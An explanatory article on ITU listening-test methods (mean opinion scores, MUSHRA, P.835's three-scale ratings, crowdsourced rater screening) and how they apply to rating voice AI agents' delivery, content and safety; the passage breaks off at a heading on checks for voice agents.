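# What telecom listening tests can teach the evaluation of voice AI agents

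## What listening tests are and what voice agents must be tested for

A listening test is an experiment in which people hear short recordings, usually of speech or music, and rate how good they sound. Telephone engineers have run such tests since the middle of the twentieth century to plan networks and choose equipment. So have broadcasters and the designers of codecs, the programs that compress sound for transmission and decompress it at the other end. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telephone and radio standards, publishes the main procedures, including whom to recruit, what to play them and which words to print on the rating scale.

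Developers of voice agents now face a problem that looks similar. A voice agent is an AI system that holds a spoken conversation, such as one that answers the phone at a clinic. Its developers want to know whether people like talking to it and whether it does any harm. One way to find out is to ask people to listen and judge. Telephone engineers have decades of practice in turning people's opinions into usable numbers, so their methods are an obvious choice to borrow. How far developers can rely on those methods depends on what the raters are judging.

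### Why engineers needed listeners

Until about 1930 the Bell System, the dominant American telephone company, rated its circuits by how much loudness they lost. Its engineers knew that noise, distortion and sidetone (the talker's own voice coming back through the earpiece) also spoiled a call, but they had no way to combine these with loudness in one figure. In 1932 and 1937, Bell introduced telephone sets that made speech much easier to understand but were not much louder than the old ones, so a loudness rating barely reflected the improvement. According to *A Revised Telephone Transmission Rating Plan* (1955), Bell responded with a rating called "effective loss", based on how often listeners asked the talker to repeat something.

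Counting repetitions catches speech that people cannot follow, but misses speech that they can follow and dislike. *Voiceband Quality-of-Service Issues in the Post Divestiture Environment* (Hoffmeyer, 1985), a US government report, distinguishes intelligibility from quality in this way. A system can be perfectly intelligible and still sound unnatural or make the speaker unrecognizable. Telephone customers expect to recognize a relative's voice, while an air traffic controller doesn't need to recognize the pilot's.

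Telephone companies ultimately cared about whether customers were satisfied, and they planned around it. The British Post Office, which then ran the country's telephones, set its target as the percentage of connections that could give customers a defined degree of satisfaction in conversation. It had to get the data from laboratory tests on people, and did so even though *Calculation of opinion scores for telephone connections* (Richards, 1974) called such tests "expensive, time consuming and rather imprecise" unless they were run on a large scale.

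Hoffmeyer notes that engineers could measure loss, noise and echo fairly easily, but had not fully worked out how these combine to affect the quality a caller perceives. This became more of a problem after the break-up of the American telephone monopoly, when a typical long-distance call passed through three separate companies. The call could still be bad even if each company's segment met its own specification.

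Software that predicts listeners' ratings has since become common, and people often call it "objective". Möller and Köster (2017) avoid the word in *Review of recent standardization activities in speech quality of experience* because developers tune all these models to reproduce the results of tests on people. The models depend on human ratings because they estimate an opinion. The ITU definition of quality of experience that Möller and Köster quote is "the degree of delight or annoyance of the user", which no instrument can measure directly. The models also become outdated. ITU's catalogue of telephone standards, *Telephone transmission quality, telephone installations, local line networks*, shows that ITU deleted one of the best known, P.862, for this reason in January 2024 and now refers users to P.863.

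### The main standards

The central document for telephone speech is ITU's *Methods for Subjective Determination of Transmission Quality* (1993), or P.80, which covers conversation tests, listening tests, and interviews and surveys. ITU revised it in August 1996 as *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality*, or P.800, which remains in force. A predecessor, P.74, recommended conversation tests and allowed listening-only tests as a supplement under certain conditions. But ITU's handbook, *Practical Procedures for Subjective Testing*, describes listening tests as the most widely used method, partly because they are simple.

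P.800 contains the two basic designs the rest of the field builds on. In absolute category rating (ACR), the listener hears one recording and picks one of five words to rate it, from "bad" to "excellent". In a paired comparison, the listener hears two recordings in turn and chooses between them or rates the difference. P.800 has two versions of paired comparison. In degradation category rating, the listener compares a processed recording with a high-quality original and rates how annoying the damage is. In comparison category rating, which ITU added in 1996, the listener compares two recordings with no high-quality reference.

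Broadcasters needed a more sensitive test, because modern codecs can do so little damage that an ordinary listener hears none. ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), first issued in 1994 and known as BS.1116, describes one. The listener switches freely among three recordings, A, B and C. A is the original. B and C are the processed version and a second copy of the original, called the hidden reference, in an order the listener doesn't know. The listener grades both against A, from 5.0 (imperceptible impairment) to 1.0 (very annoying). Only people with expertise in hearing such faults may take part, and ITU says the results are not primarily meant to describe the general public. It also warns against using the method for obvious faults, where a simpler test takes less time and effort and may be more reliable.

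That left a gap at intermediate quality, where internet audio soon fell. A project group of the European Broadcasting Union tried the telephone methods on broadcast material. With a reasonable number of listeners, none of them combined an absolute scale, a comparison with a reference and small margins of error. BS.1116 discriminated poorly at the lower end of its scale. So in 2001 ITU issued BS.1534, now in force as *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015). It is usually called MUSHRA, for "multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor".

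A MUSHRA listener rates several versions of a recording side by side from 0 to 100, comparing them with the labelled original. The versions include a hidden copy of the original and at least two anchors, which are deliberately degraded copies of known quality. One standard anchor has everything above 3.5 kHz filtered out, and the other everything above 7 kHz. Ideally the scores fall between 20 and 80. ITU cautions that the test may be invalid if most conditions score above 80, perhaps because the listeners were too inexperienced, the material too easy or the method unsuitable. ITU also criticizes the common use of the name for tests that have no reference or anchors.

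The newest recommendation in the family, ITU's *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (P.808), covers tests held outside the laboratory. The experimenter recruits listeners through an online platform, and they rate speech at home on their own equipment, so the experimenter needs other ways to check on them. The first edition (ITU, 2018) and later ones present this approach as a complement to the laboratory tests of P.800.

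### From a recording to a mean opinion score

A small ACR test shows where the number comes from. Suppose an engineer wants to know how speech sounds after a new codec has compressed it. The engineer records a talker reading two short sentences, runs the recording through the codec and plays the result to 24 listeners in a quiet room, mixed in random order with recordings from other codecs. That is a realistic size, since tests of telephone equipment usually have 20 to 100 listeners and sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, according to the *Listening Experiment Archive*, a web page of the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, a US government laboratory that runs such tests. Each listener hears the recording and picks a word, and the analyst later assigns a number to each word. The counts here are invented.

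| Answer | Value | Listeners | Value × listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Good | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| Fair | 3 | 8 | 24 |
| Poor | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Bad | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 24 | 82 |

The mean opinion score (MOS) is the average, 82 ÷ 24 = 3.42. The individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.02. Dividing that by the square root of 24 gives a standard error of 0.21 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.99 to 3.85. If a rival codec scored 3.6 in the same test, the engineer would have little reason to prefer it, unless comparing each listener's ratings of the two codecs showed a consistent difference in its favor.

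An average also hides how the answers are distributed. Fourteen listeners saying "excellent", one "fair" and nine "bad" would also add up to 82 and give the same 3.42, even though more than a third of the panel rated the codec "bad". Hoffmeyer describes a simple remedy that telephone engineers used, which was to plot the percentage of answers that were good or better and the percentage that were poor or worse. These are 50% and 17% in the table, compared with 58% and 38% for the divided panel.

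A serious test would need more than one voice. Hoffmeyer reports codec tests that required at least two men and two women as talkers, because a codec can handle one person's speech better than another's. There is also an old dispute about whether to average ratings like "fair" and "good". Möller and Köster acknowledge it and observe that averaging persists because it is simple.

### Why a bare score means little

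A reader who sees the 3.42 quoted in a brochure cannot tell from the number what kind of test produced it, and many kinds of test use the same five words. ITU wrote a separate standard, *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology* (2016), or P.800.1, to reduce this confusion. Under the standard, the label on a score must show whether the score concerns listening, talking or conversation, and whether it came from people, from a model that analyses the signal or from a model for planning networks. Further labels give the audio bandwidth and whether the interface was electrical or acoustic.

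Labels on a mean opinion score (MOS) matter because the score depends on the type of test, the bandwidth and the scale. Half a second of delay doesn't change how a recording sounds, so a line with that delay may score well in a listening test even though two people talking on it will keep interrupting each other. Delay is one of the faults for which ITU recommends conversation tests. A recording of traditional telephone speech (300 to 3,400 Hz) may sound fine among other narrowband recordings but dull next to wideband ones (50 to 7,000 Hz). The standard P.82, which ITU deleted only in 2009, used a four-point MOS, on which 3.4 is a very different result from 3.4 on a five-point scale.

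The labels in P.800.1 are necessary for evaluating a voice agent but not sufficient. A reader who sees that an agent "scored 4.3" also needs to know whether the raters spoke with it or listened to a recording of it, and whether they rated its voice or its answers.

### What voice agents ask of raters

Developers build voice agents in two ways. Some chain three components: speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads it out. Others train a single speech-to-speech model that takes in and produces sound.

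Telephone standards have long included methods for asking people about automatic systems as well as phone lines. P.85 covers synthetic speech. It gives listeners an information-seeking task and treats the quality rating as secondary, so that they attend to the message roughly as a real caller would. P.851 covers whole spoken dialogue systems, such as the automatic voice portals of the early 2000s. As Möller and Köster describe it, the experimenter gives participants tasks, mostly presented as pictures, to carry out with the system, and they fill in questionnaires before the experiment, after each task and at the end. P.852 covers text chatbots. These methods still collect users' reports of their experience, though, so a caller who gets the wrong train time from a pleasant, efficient system may rate it highly because they don't yet know about the mistake.

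In preference evaluation, raters choose which of two agents, or two replies, they prefer. The format is the same as a paired comparison of two codecs, where both recordings contain the same sentence in the same voice, so only the processing can explain the listener's choice. But two agents that answer the same question usually differ in wording and facts as well as voice, so the vote doesn't show why the rater preferred one.

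Safety evaluation, by contrast, aims to find out whether an agent's behaviour could cause harm, how severe the harm would be and how often it would occur. A rater might hear a recorded exchange and have to decide whether the agent's reply was dangerous, regardless of whether they enjoyed listening to it.

### Delivery and content

Both kinds of evaluation mix delivery and content. Delivery is how the agent sounds, including its voice, pace, intonation and signal quality, and content is what it says. A semantic judgment is a judgment about content, such as whether a reply is true, helpful, appropriate or harmful.

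When a listener rates a crackle on the line as "very annoying", they are reporting their own perception, which is what the engineer wants to measure. Another listener may barely notice the same crackle, and neither of them is mistaken. A listener can be careless or misread the scale, but how annoying the crackle was to them depends only on their perception.

A caller who has already taken the maximum daily dose of paracetamol might ask a voice agent whether they can also take a cold remedy that contains it. If the agent says yes in a warm, confident voice, all 24 listeners on a panel might rate the reply as excellent advice. They would all be wrong, because the extra dose can damage the liver, whatever the listeners think of the reply. But a listener who says only "I prefer this agent" is not mistaken about that preference, even if it rests on believing the bad advice.

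The boundary does not run neatly between sound and meaning. Whether a reply was tedious or rude is a question about content, but the listener's reaction is a large part of what a developer wants to know. Telephone engineers have also long used listening tests with right answers. In the Diagnostic Rhyme Test, which Hoffmeyer describes, the listener hears a word and marks which of two rhyming words the talker said. The experimenter chose the word and so knows the answer, and a wrong choice counts against the telephone system. A listener who approves of the paracetamol advice may have heard flawless sound but lacks the knowledge to judge the advice, so somebody has to establish the right answer by means other than listening.

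## The question and the rating scale

A listener's opinion is the right evidence for how an agent sounds, but the score depends on what the experimenter asks and which answers the scale allows.

### Rating one recording or comparing two

The three rating formats in P.800 are sensitive to different faults. Absolute category rating (ACR) suits an overall judgment, but listeners can miss small differences because they have nothing to compare the recording to. Degradation category rating lets them hear the original too, but its scale runs only from 5 (inaudible damage) to 1 (very annoying), so it can't show that a filter has made a noisy call clearer. Comparison category rating can show improvement, because listeners hear the two versions in random order and rate the second against the first, from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better).

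The rating format can change which fault listeners judge worst. Naderi, Möller and Cutler (2021), in *Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing*, ran a comparison test on 48 kinds of degraded speech that a laboratory panel had already rated with ACR. The two sets of scores broadly agreed (correlation 0.86), but seven conditions changed rank considerably. Speech with 20% of its data packets missing came last under ACR but 22nd in the comparison test. Naderi and colleagues suspect that the gaps bothered people less when they had also heard the clean version and knew what the sentence said. Speech passed through a narrow filter dropped from 25th under ACR to 37th in the comparison test, perhaps because listeners could now hear what the filter had removed.

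If that explanation is right, a rater comparing two voice agents' replies to the same question may find a garbled second reply clear because the first has already supplied the information. Playing each pair in both orders spreads this advantage evenly between the agents, but raters still hear two replies where a caller would hear only one.

Comparisons do have an advantage when two systems are close. Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023), in *MOS vs. AB*, repeated 113 of Google's listening tests of synthetic speech. When listeners directly compared two systems and said which sounded better, the original and repeated results correlated at 0.975. For the difference between two systems' mean opinion scores, the correlation was only 0.835. It rose to 0.945 when Camp and colleagues paired the systems at random, which made the differences larger. The benchmark paper *TTSDS2* (2025) also recommends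 comparisons, because absolute scores can bunch together at the top of the scale.

Comparison tests have two drawbacks. Naderi and colleagues put the cost of a comparison test at roughly twice that of ACR, because listeners hear two recordings for each rating. Comparison tests also don't measure absolute quality, so one agent can win even when both are dreadful.

Listeners can also answer a comparison backwards. In the first version of Naderi and colleagues' test, people could replay the two clips in any order, and some rated the one they had heard last, regardless of which one they were asked about. The second version played each clip once, in a fixed order, and asked about "the second clip".

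### Why P.835 asks three questions

Software that removes traffic noise from a call often damages the speech as well. If listeners give a single rating, some will reward the quiet and others will penalize the damaged voice. *Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms in Crowdsourcing* (Naderi and Cutler, 2020) explains that overall ratings become less reliable because listeners are unsure what "quality" covers and weigh the two effects differently.

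The standard remedy is ITU's *Subjective test methodology for evaluating speech communication systems* (2026), or P.835, which splits the question into three. The listener rates the speech from 1 (very distorted) to 5 (not distorted), the background from 1 (very intrusive) to 5 (not noticeable), and finally the overall quality from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). ITU issued the first edition in November 2003. The revision it approved on 29 July 2026 keeps the three ratings and covers speech in noise generally, as well as noise suppression.

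Naderi and Cutler built an online version and used it to judge a 2021 competition between noise suppressors. A few results show what the extra ratings add.

| Recording | Background | Speech | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 2.61 | 3.89 | 2.77 |
| Team 36 | 4.66 | 3.90 | 3.78 |
| Team 18 | 4.52 | 3.50 | 3.42 |
| Team 16 | 3.76 | 3.79 | 3.37 |
| Team 28 | 3.60 | 2.86 | 2.64 |

Teams 16 and 18 have almost the same overall score, but one needs to remove more noise and the other needs to stop damaging the voice. Team 28 raised the background rating by a full point but lowered the speech rating by slightly more, and listeners liked its output less than the untouched recording as a result. Its developers could not have identified this cause from its overall score of 2.64 alone.

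The separate ratings also reveal how listeners combine them. Naderi and Cutler fitted this equation to the competition results and a set of reference recordings:

overall = −0.844 + 0.644 × speech + 0.452 × background

In this equation, a one-point gain in the background rating offsets a loss of about 0.7 points in the speech rating. The method costs about twice as much as ACR because listeners must replay the clip before each rating. Naderi and Cutler kept the replays because playing the clip only once significantly changed the results.

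Other tests use more specific scales, all of which concern sound. P.806, from ITU (2014), has ordinary listeners rate six kinds of degradation, as well as loudness and overall quality. *Multi-dimensional Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing* (Naderi, Cutler and Ristea, 2023) uses seven scales, including separate ones for reverberation and for interruptions in the speech.

### How wording and labels change the score

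Developers of synthetic speech usually ask how natural it sounds, but researchers disagree on what "natural" means. Pandey, Le Maguer and Harte (2025), in *What is Naturalness?*, distinguish sounding human from sounding appropriate to the setting. A voice could sound entirely human and still be wrong for a clinic's telephone line. Shirali-Shahreza and Penn (2023), in *Better Replacement for TTS Naturalness Evaluation*, ran a typical test, then asked listeners what they had taken "naturalness" to mean.

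A few extra words in the instructions can narrow the question to one meaning, which changes the scores. In *Rating Naturalness in Speech Synthesis*, Dall, Yamagishi and King (2014) played 32 people recordings of human speakers, some from unscripted conversation and some read from a page. Everyone rated the sentences from 1 (very unnatural) to 5 (very natural). One group received no further guidance, and the other two were each given one extra phrase.

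| Instruction | Read speech | Conversational speech |
|---|---|---|
| "how natural you find the sentence" | 2.98 | 4.23 |
| with "if you were having a conversation" | 2.62 | 4.04 |
| with "if somebody was reading aloud" | 3.67 | 3.74 |

All three groups heard the same recordings, but the five words about reading aloud raised the read speech's rating by 0.7 points and eliminated a lead of more than a point.

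Researchers often leave out the details readers need to allow for such effects. *Stuck in the MOS pit* (Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) surveyed papers from two speech conferences in 2021 and 2022. Most did not report the scale labels, the step size or the instructions, and many left it unclear whether listeners had rated naturalness or overall quality. Kirkland and colleagues also tested the same recordings with different instructions and step sizes, and found that both could change a system's score.

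The labels vary too. Camp and colleagues describe a scale from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, with "poor" at 1 and "bad" at 2, the reverse of the order in P.800. Even with the standard order, listeners may not see the step from "bad" to "poor" as equal to the step from "good" to "excellent", but averaging the ratings treats them as equal. *Automatic design optimization of preference-based subjective evaluation with online learning* (2024) lists such unequal steps among the biases that a choice between two items avoids.

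Fixed wording doesn't guarantee that listeners will interpret it the same way either. Naderi, Möller and Cutler repeated a comparison test from the early 1990s and found a correlation of only 0.17 with the original scores. The original panel had hardly marked down background noise. Naderi and colleagues suggest that those listeners expected telephone calls to be noisy, and that the equipment also made the test room noisy.

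### Rating an agent's delivery and content separately

A test for agents modeled on P.835 could ask for one rating of delivery, one of content and one overall. A second experiment by Dall and colleagues comes close to testing this idea, though for naturalness rather than truth or helpfulness. They asked a speaker to reread transcripts of her own earlier conversation, which kept the words the same and changed only the delivery. They also showed people written sentences, some transcribed from conversation and others taken from novels and news, and asked them to imagine hearing each one.

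People told to think of reading aloud rated conversational delivery above read delivery (4.07 to 3.36). With text alone, people given that instruction rated bookish sentences above conversational ones (3.76 to 3.07). In the first experiment, where delivery and wording varied together, the same instruction produced no significant difference, apparently because the two preferences cancelled out. Anyone who saw only the combined rating might have concluded that these listeners had no preference about delivery or wording.

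This is a good reason to judge an agent's content and delivery separately, but Dall and colleagues separated the two by changing what people received. P.835 relies on listeners to attend to one part of a recording at a time, which is reasonable when the parts are a voice and a background hum. A rater told to ignore an agent's pleasant voice and judge only its advice may be unable to do so. It would be safer to have one group judge content from transcripts and another judge delivery from the same script read in several voices. Some raters would still need to hear the complete reply, because a transcript would not show that the agent's "fifteen milligrams" sounded like "fifty".

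The overall rating is harder to apply to voice agents. In Naderi and Cutler's equation, a quieter background can compensate for worse speech, which fairly describes how people experience a call. But a warm voice cannot compensate for dangerous advice about paracetamol. An overall score can measure how satisfied the raters were, but the content has to meet a separate minimum standard.

A single content rating would also bring back the problem that P.835 was meant to solve, since a reply can be accurate but rude. Telephone standards offer little help so far. The study group responsible for P.835 has only just approved work on a method for rating the quality of text, according to ITU's *Executive Summary, SG12, June 2026* (2026).

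### Sounding human and being good to talk to

Even when the words are identical, an evaluator must choose what to ask listeners about the delivery. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) tested two questions on the same recordings. They took 120 turns, each of 8 to 30 words, that actors had improvised as customer-service representatives in role-played calls to businesses such as banks and airlines. Six commercial speech synthesis systems then spoke the same words, each in eight voices. All the audio went through a simulated telephone line.

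On each trial, the listener heard what the customer had just said and then two versions of the reply. One group answered "Which agent sounds more like a real person?" and the other "Which agent would you prefer to talk to?" In the first study, 455 listeners compared the systems with each other. In the second, 199 different listeners compared each system with the original actor, without knowing that either voice was human.

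The systems ranked differently on the two questions. Each figure below is the estimated chance that a listener would choose that system over an average one. The estimates come from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices.

| System | Sounds more human | Prefer to talk to |
|---|---|---|
| Rime | 68% | 49% |
| Deepgram | 55% | 40% |
| ElevenLabs | 51% | 61% |
| Google | 33% | 49% |

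The change for ElevenLabs could be due to chance, but the other three changes were statistically significant. Cartesia did well on both questions, and OpenAI came last on both. These results are for specific products, such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts, and may not hold for the same companies' other models.

Against the actors, the systems won 19% of the trials on sounding human and 36% on preference. Listeners preferred Cartesia to the actor 49% of the time, though they could still tell which sounded more human. Part of the rise from 19% to 36% may reflect disagreement among listeners. If they differ more about which voice they like than about which sounds human, the percentage moves towards 50 even if no system has become more appealing. Girard and colleagues ruled out a similar explanation for the changed rankings in the first study, but report no such check for the comparison with actors.

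The choice of voice mattered nearly as much as the choice of system. On both questions, the spread among one system's voices was about three-quarters of the spread among the systems. Deepgram's voices varied the most, on the question about sounding human. By the model's estimate, a Deepgram voice one standard deviation above the system's average would beat an average one about 70% of the time on that question. Google's voices hardly differed on it. So a developer who tests two agents with one voice each can't tell whether listeners preferred the system or the voice.

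Automatic scores could not replace either question. Girard and colleagues tried three programs that predict listeners' naturalness ratings: UTMOS, UTMOSv2 and NISQA. Recordings with higher UTMOS or UTMOSv2 scores were *less* likely to be judged the more human-sounding, and NISQA scores showed no relationship to those judgments. None of the three programs reliably predicted listeners' preferences, and all three scored the human actors below every synthesis system.

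Some features of the delivery were more informative. On both questions, listeners tended to choose faster speech with fewer pauses between clauses. They also tended to prefer speech with more varied pitch, but the link between pitch variation and sounding human was significantly weaker. These are correlations, so speeding up an agent or varying its pitch might not make people like it more. The study also used replies people had improvised, and a language model's wording could change what listeners want from the voice.

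### What a preference question for agents must specify

Listeners who answer "Which agent is better?" have to choose a criterion before they can choose an agent. Suppose agent A has the nicer voice and agent B gives more useful answers. If 60 of 100 raters judge by voice and 40 by usefulness, A wins 60 to 40. If the split is reversed in another panel, B wins by the same margin, even though neither agent has changed and every rater has answered honestly. More raters would make the result more precise, but would not show which criterion had decided it.

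A usable question has to describe the situation and specify what the rater is choosing. For a clinic's agent, it might read: "You have called to move an appointment. Both agents moved it to the time you wanted. Which would you rather speak to on your next call?" This wording makes clear that the rater should answer as the patient and that both agents handled the booking equally well. The experimenter must check before the test that both agents did move the appointment correctly. If the agents differ in accuracy, the experimenter must decide whether to tell raters before they choose. If raters don't know about a mistake, their preference may predict whether callers hang up satisfied, but not whether they would call again after missing the appointment.

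The answer options need the same care. When listeners must pick one of two agents, a result near 50% can mean that they have no preference or that half of them strongly prefer each agent. The seven-point comparison scale can distinguish these cases because it has a midpoint for "about the same" and records how strong each preference is. Asking raters afterwards what they based their choice on, as Shirali-Shahreza and Penn did, can reveal whether they answered the question as intended.

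## Screening listeners before and after the test

Even a carefully worded question produces useless answers if the rater has the sound off or clicks at random. Experimenters can exclude unsuitable people before the test (pre-screening) or exclude people afterwards because of their answers (post-screening).

In a laboratory, staff can see that a listener is wearing headphones and hear that the room is quiet. For online tests, P.808 uses a series of checks instead.

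### The checks in P.808

ITU approved the current edition of P.808 in June 2021. Three experimenters had already tried the 2018 edition, each repeating a different laboratory test on a different online platform. Their tests show what the checks look like in practice.

The experimenter first checks eligibility by opening the job only to workers with a good record and asking about their hearing, language, listening device and any professional work on speech quality. The test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, was open only to people with more than 500 accepted jobs and an approval rate above 98%.

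The next check is for hearing. In the Mechanical Turk test, workers listened to three spoken digits in noise 11.2 decibels stronger than the speech and typed what they heard. They did this five times, and 133 of the 327 people who tried it failed.

In the headset test, listeners solve a short sum, with some digits played in the left ear and some in the right. Someone wearing a single earbud misses part of the sum, though someone with two loudspeakers could still get it right. Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, added a second check, in which the worker's browser lists the connected audio devices. This check found a headset in only 40% of sessions, but browsers often don't list headphones that lack a microphone, so a missing headset is weak evidence that the worker wasn't wearing headphones.

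The environment test catches noisy rooms and poor equipment. The worker hears four pairs of clips and picks the better one in each. In the Mechanical Turk test, the clips in each pair differed by 0.6 points in laboratory ratings, a difference that people with normal hearing can detect in a calm room. A room can become noisy, so Naderi and Cutler repeat this test, but only when more than 30 minutes have passed. This cut workers' total time by 40% compared with repeating it before every batch of clips.

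After a short training round, the worker rates 5 to 15 clips, two of which are there to check the worker. One is a gold question, a clip whose correct rating the experimenter already knows. A worker who rates a clean recording "bad" may have misread the scale or may not be listening. The other is a trapping question, which starts like any other clip until a new voice interrupts and tells the worker which answer to choose. In the test on the Microworkers platform, the requested answer never matched the clip's real quality, so a worker who judged the sound and ignored the message would fail.

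Finally, the experimenter looks for suspicious patterns, such as identical ratings for every clip or an impossibly short working time.

Naderi and Cutler's software rejects the work if the person didn't play every clip to the end, failed the headset sum or missed the trapping question. It accepts the work but leaves the ratings out of the analysis if the person failed the environment test, got the gold question wrong or gave nearly identical ratings throughout. Accepting the work seems fair to someone who worked honestly beside a busy road. The software, now called *P.808 Toolkit*, also runs P.835 tests and echo tests.

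### How closely online scores match laboratory scores

Naderi and Cutler used their software to repeat a laboratory test of speech with 50 kinds of transmission damage. The laboratory had collected 96 ratings for each kind. When Naderi and Cutler drew the same number at random from their online ratings, the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.954 with the laboratory's. The typical gap between the two was 0.24 points on the five-point scale. Online listeners therefore ranked the kinds of damage in nearly the same order as the laboratory panel, but a difference of 0.2 between an online score and a laboratory score means little.

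They then ran the same test of noise suppressors five times, on separate days and with new workers each time. The scores from different runs had an average correlation of 0.994, although their overall level drifted from day to day. Measuring each suppressor's gain over the unprocessed recording removed most of the drift. The best suppressor gained between 0.42 and 0.52 points in every run.

The three experimenters who tried the 2018 edition also found good agreement with the laboratory, with a median correlation of 0.93 and a median gap of 0.34 points. After correcting for overall differences in how the two groups used the scale, they counted the kinds of damage on which the scores still differed by more than half a point.

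| Platform | Hearing check | Room check | Gaps above half a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | Digits in noise | Four pairs of clips | 1 |
| Clickworker | Faint noises, but no exclusions | Microphone recording | 6 |
| Microworkers | Worker's own report | Worker's own report | 9 |

The test with the strictest checks matched the laboratory results most closely. Its one large gap was for very quiet speech, perhaps because online workers set their own volume during training, while the laboratory fixed it. The other two tests each had large gaps in about 12% of conditions. Strict screening could plausibly explain the difference, but the tests also used different languages, recordings and kinds of damage, and the Mechanical Turk test had about twice as many ratings per condition.

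In simulations based on all three tests, the benefit of extra ratings levelled off at about 60 to 100 valid ratings per condition. Even with that many ratings, an online test cost roughly €2,550, compared with €15,000 in a laboratory.

### What each check contributes

A good match with the laboratory shows that the whole procedure works, but not which checks are responsible. Naderi and Cutler investigated this by splitting the submissions from their five repeated runs into those that passed a check and those that failed it, then measuring how well each group's scores agreed across the five days.

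| Check | Correlation between runs, passed | Correlation between runs, failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gold question | 0.995 | 0.824 |
| Environment test | 0.994 | 0.855 |
| Headset detection by browser | 0.981 | 0.992 |
| All checks together | 0.994 | 0.893 |

The gold question and the environment test both separated consistent submissions from inconsistent ones by a statistically significant margin. Headset detection did not, which is unsurprising because it misses so many headphones. But the benefit of the two successful checks is probably smaller than the table suggests. On average, about 89% of submissions passed the screening, so the "failed" scores come from far fewer ratings and would vary more from day to day even if those workers had been just as careful. Naderi and Cutler warn that the unequal group sizes prevent an exact estimate.

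Across all five runs, only eight submissions failed a trapping question, partly because workers had already seen an example in training. But trapping questions may also work by making people more careful. In an experiment that Deutsche Telekom reported to ITU in 2017, Naderi and colleagues divided 179 workers among four versions of a speech test. One version had no trapping questions. In another, a recorded voice said that the team wanted conscientious work, then told the listener which answer to select.

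With this message, the correlation with laboratory scores rose from 0.886 to 0.909. The confidence intervals of the online and laboratory scores overlapped for 35 of the 50 conditions, compared with 27 without traps. Only two responses failed the trap, so removing bad data cannot explain much of the improvement. A third version, in which workers identified animal sounds hidden in the clips, led to 46 rejections but produced the same correlation of 0.909.

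The evidence that traps change behaviour is weaker than it looks. Naderi and colleagues report the rise from 27 to 35 as significant (p = 0.023), but their calculation treats 27 as a fixed benchmark. An ordinary comparison of the two counts gives a p-value of about 0.10. The group without traps also didn't finish all its ratings, which could have lowered its correlation. Traps are still worth including because they take little effort to add.

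### How many random answers get through

The strength of an attention check depends on how often a person could pass by luck. Suppose a test has four checks with two possible answers each. A rater who answers at random passes all four with probability

½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16

so about 10 of every 160 such raters get through. Two trapping questions on a five-point scale do better, since a random rater passes both only one time in 25.

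Strict checks also remove some careful raters. If a careful rater gets 5% of the two-choice checks wrong, the chance of passing all four is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Allowing one mistake raises that to nearly 99%, but it also raises a random rater's chance from 1/16 to 5/16. Adding checks or answer options is usually better than allowing a mistake.

A badly designed check can also exclude people who heard the audio. In the Microworkers test, 141 people failed the attention check or the headset sum. Many had typed the individual digits instead of adding them up, which showed that they had heard everything but misread the instruction. The experimenter then accepted either answer, and the number excluded fell to 48.

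### Rules for excluding listeners afterwards

BS.1116, the method for faults most people cannot hear, has the most principled rule for excluding listeners. The ITU distinguishes between removing listeners because they cannot identify the original recording and removing them because they differ from the average, which it calls "never justifiable".

The second uses the hidden reference. On each trial the analyst subtracts the listener's grade for the hidden reference from their grade for the processed version. These differences will average about zero if the listener is guessing and below zero if they hear the damage. The analyst uses a one-sided t-test to check whether the average is far enough below zero. For example, a listener whose differences over 16 trials average −0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.8, has a t-value of −0.4 ÷ (0.8 ÷ √16) = −2.0. The usual 5% cut-off for 16 trials is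 −1.75, so the analyst keeps this listener's data. With an average of −0.2, the t-value would be −1.0, and the analyst could discard all of the listener's data. ITU recommends leaving easy items out of this calculation, because anyone can get those right.

A listener who passes screening can still have very unusual opinions. ITU gives the example of one who always identifies the processed version and always gives it the lowest possible grade. It says that removing people for such opinions would be very hard to justify, because analysts would be shaping the data to fit their expectations. An experimenter who distrusts the results should repeat the whole test with new listeners.

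MUSHRA, with its scale from 0 to 100, has two fixed limits. Under the current rules, ITU excludes a listener who

- rates the hidden reference below 90 in more than 15% of the items, or
- rates the mid-range anchor (the one filtered at 7 kHz) above 90 in more than 15% of the items.

In a test with 20 items, a listener can therefore make three such errors of either kind, and the fourth leads to exclusion. If more than a quarter of the panel rates the anchor above 90 on an item, the filtering may have done little audible damage there, so the analyst does not use that item to exclude anyone. For other unusual scores, ITU tells the analyst to investigate, perhaps by asking the listener. The analyst may delete a score only after finding that it was an error, and must report the reason.

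Television engineers do use agreement with the panel. The main rule in ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), known as BT.500, starts with the mean and standard deviation of everyone's scores for each item. A score is outlying if it lies more than two standard deviations from the mean, or more than √20 (about 4.5) if the scores don't roughly follow a normal distribution. The analyst excludes a viewer when both of these are true:

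- more than 5% of the viewer's scores are outlying
- the numbers of high and low outliers differ by less than 30% of their total.

Suppose a viewer gives 100 scores and 10 are outlying. If six are too high and four too low, the difference is 2 out of 10, or 20%, and the viewer is rejected. If nine are too high and one too low, the difference is 80% and the viewer stays. The rule is meant to catch erratic scoring. Its second condition largely prevents it from discarding people who are consistently generous or severe, although Pinson (2015), in *Subject Screening*, warns that the rule might discard them.

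ITU says analysts should apply the rule only once, and only to small panels of non-experts, such as fewer than 20 people. BT.500 also has stricter rules. One, for viewers who rate continuously as they watch, first removes anyone whose scores are strongly shifted from the average. Another removes people whose scores correlate poorly with the panel's mean.

### Checks that work for voice agents

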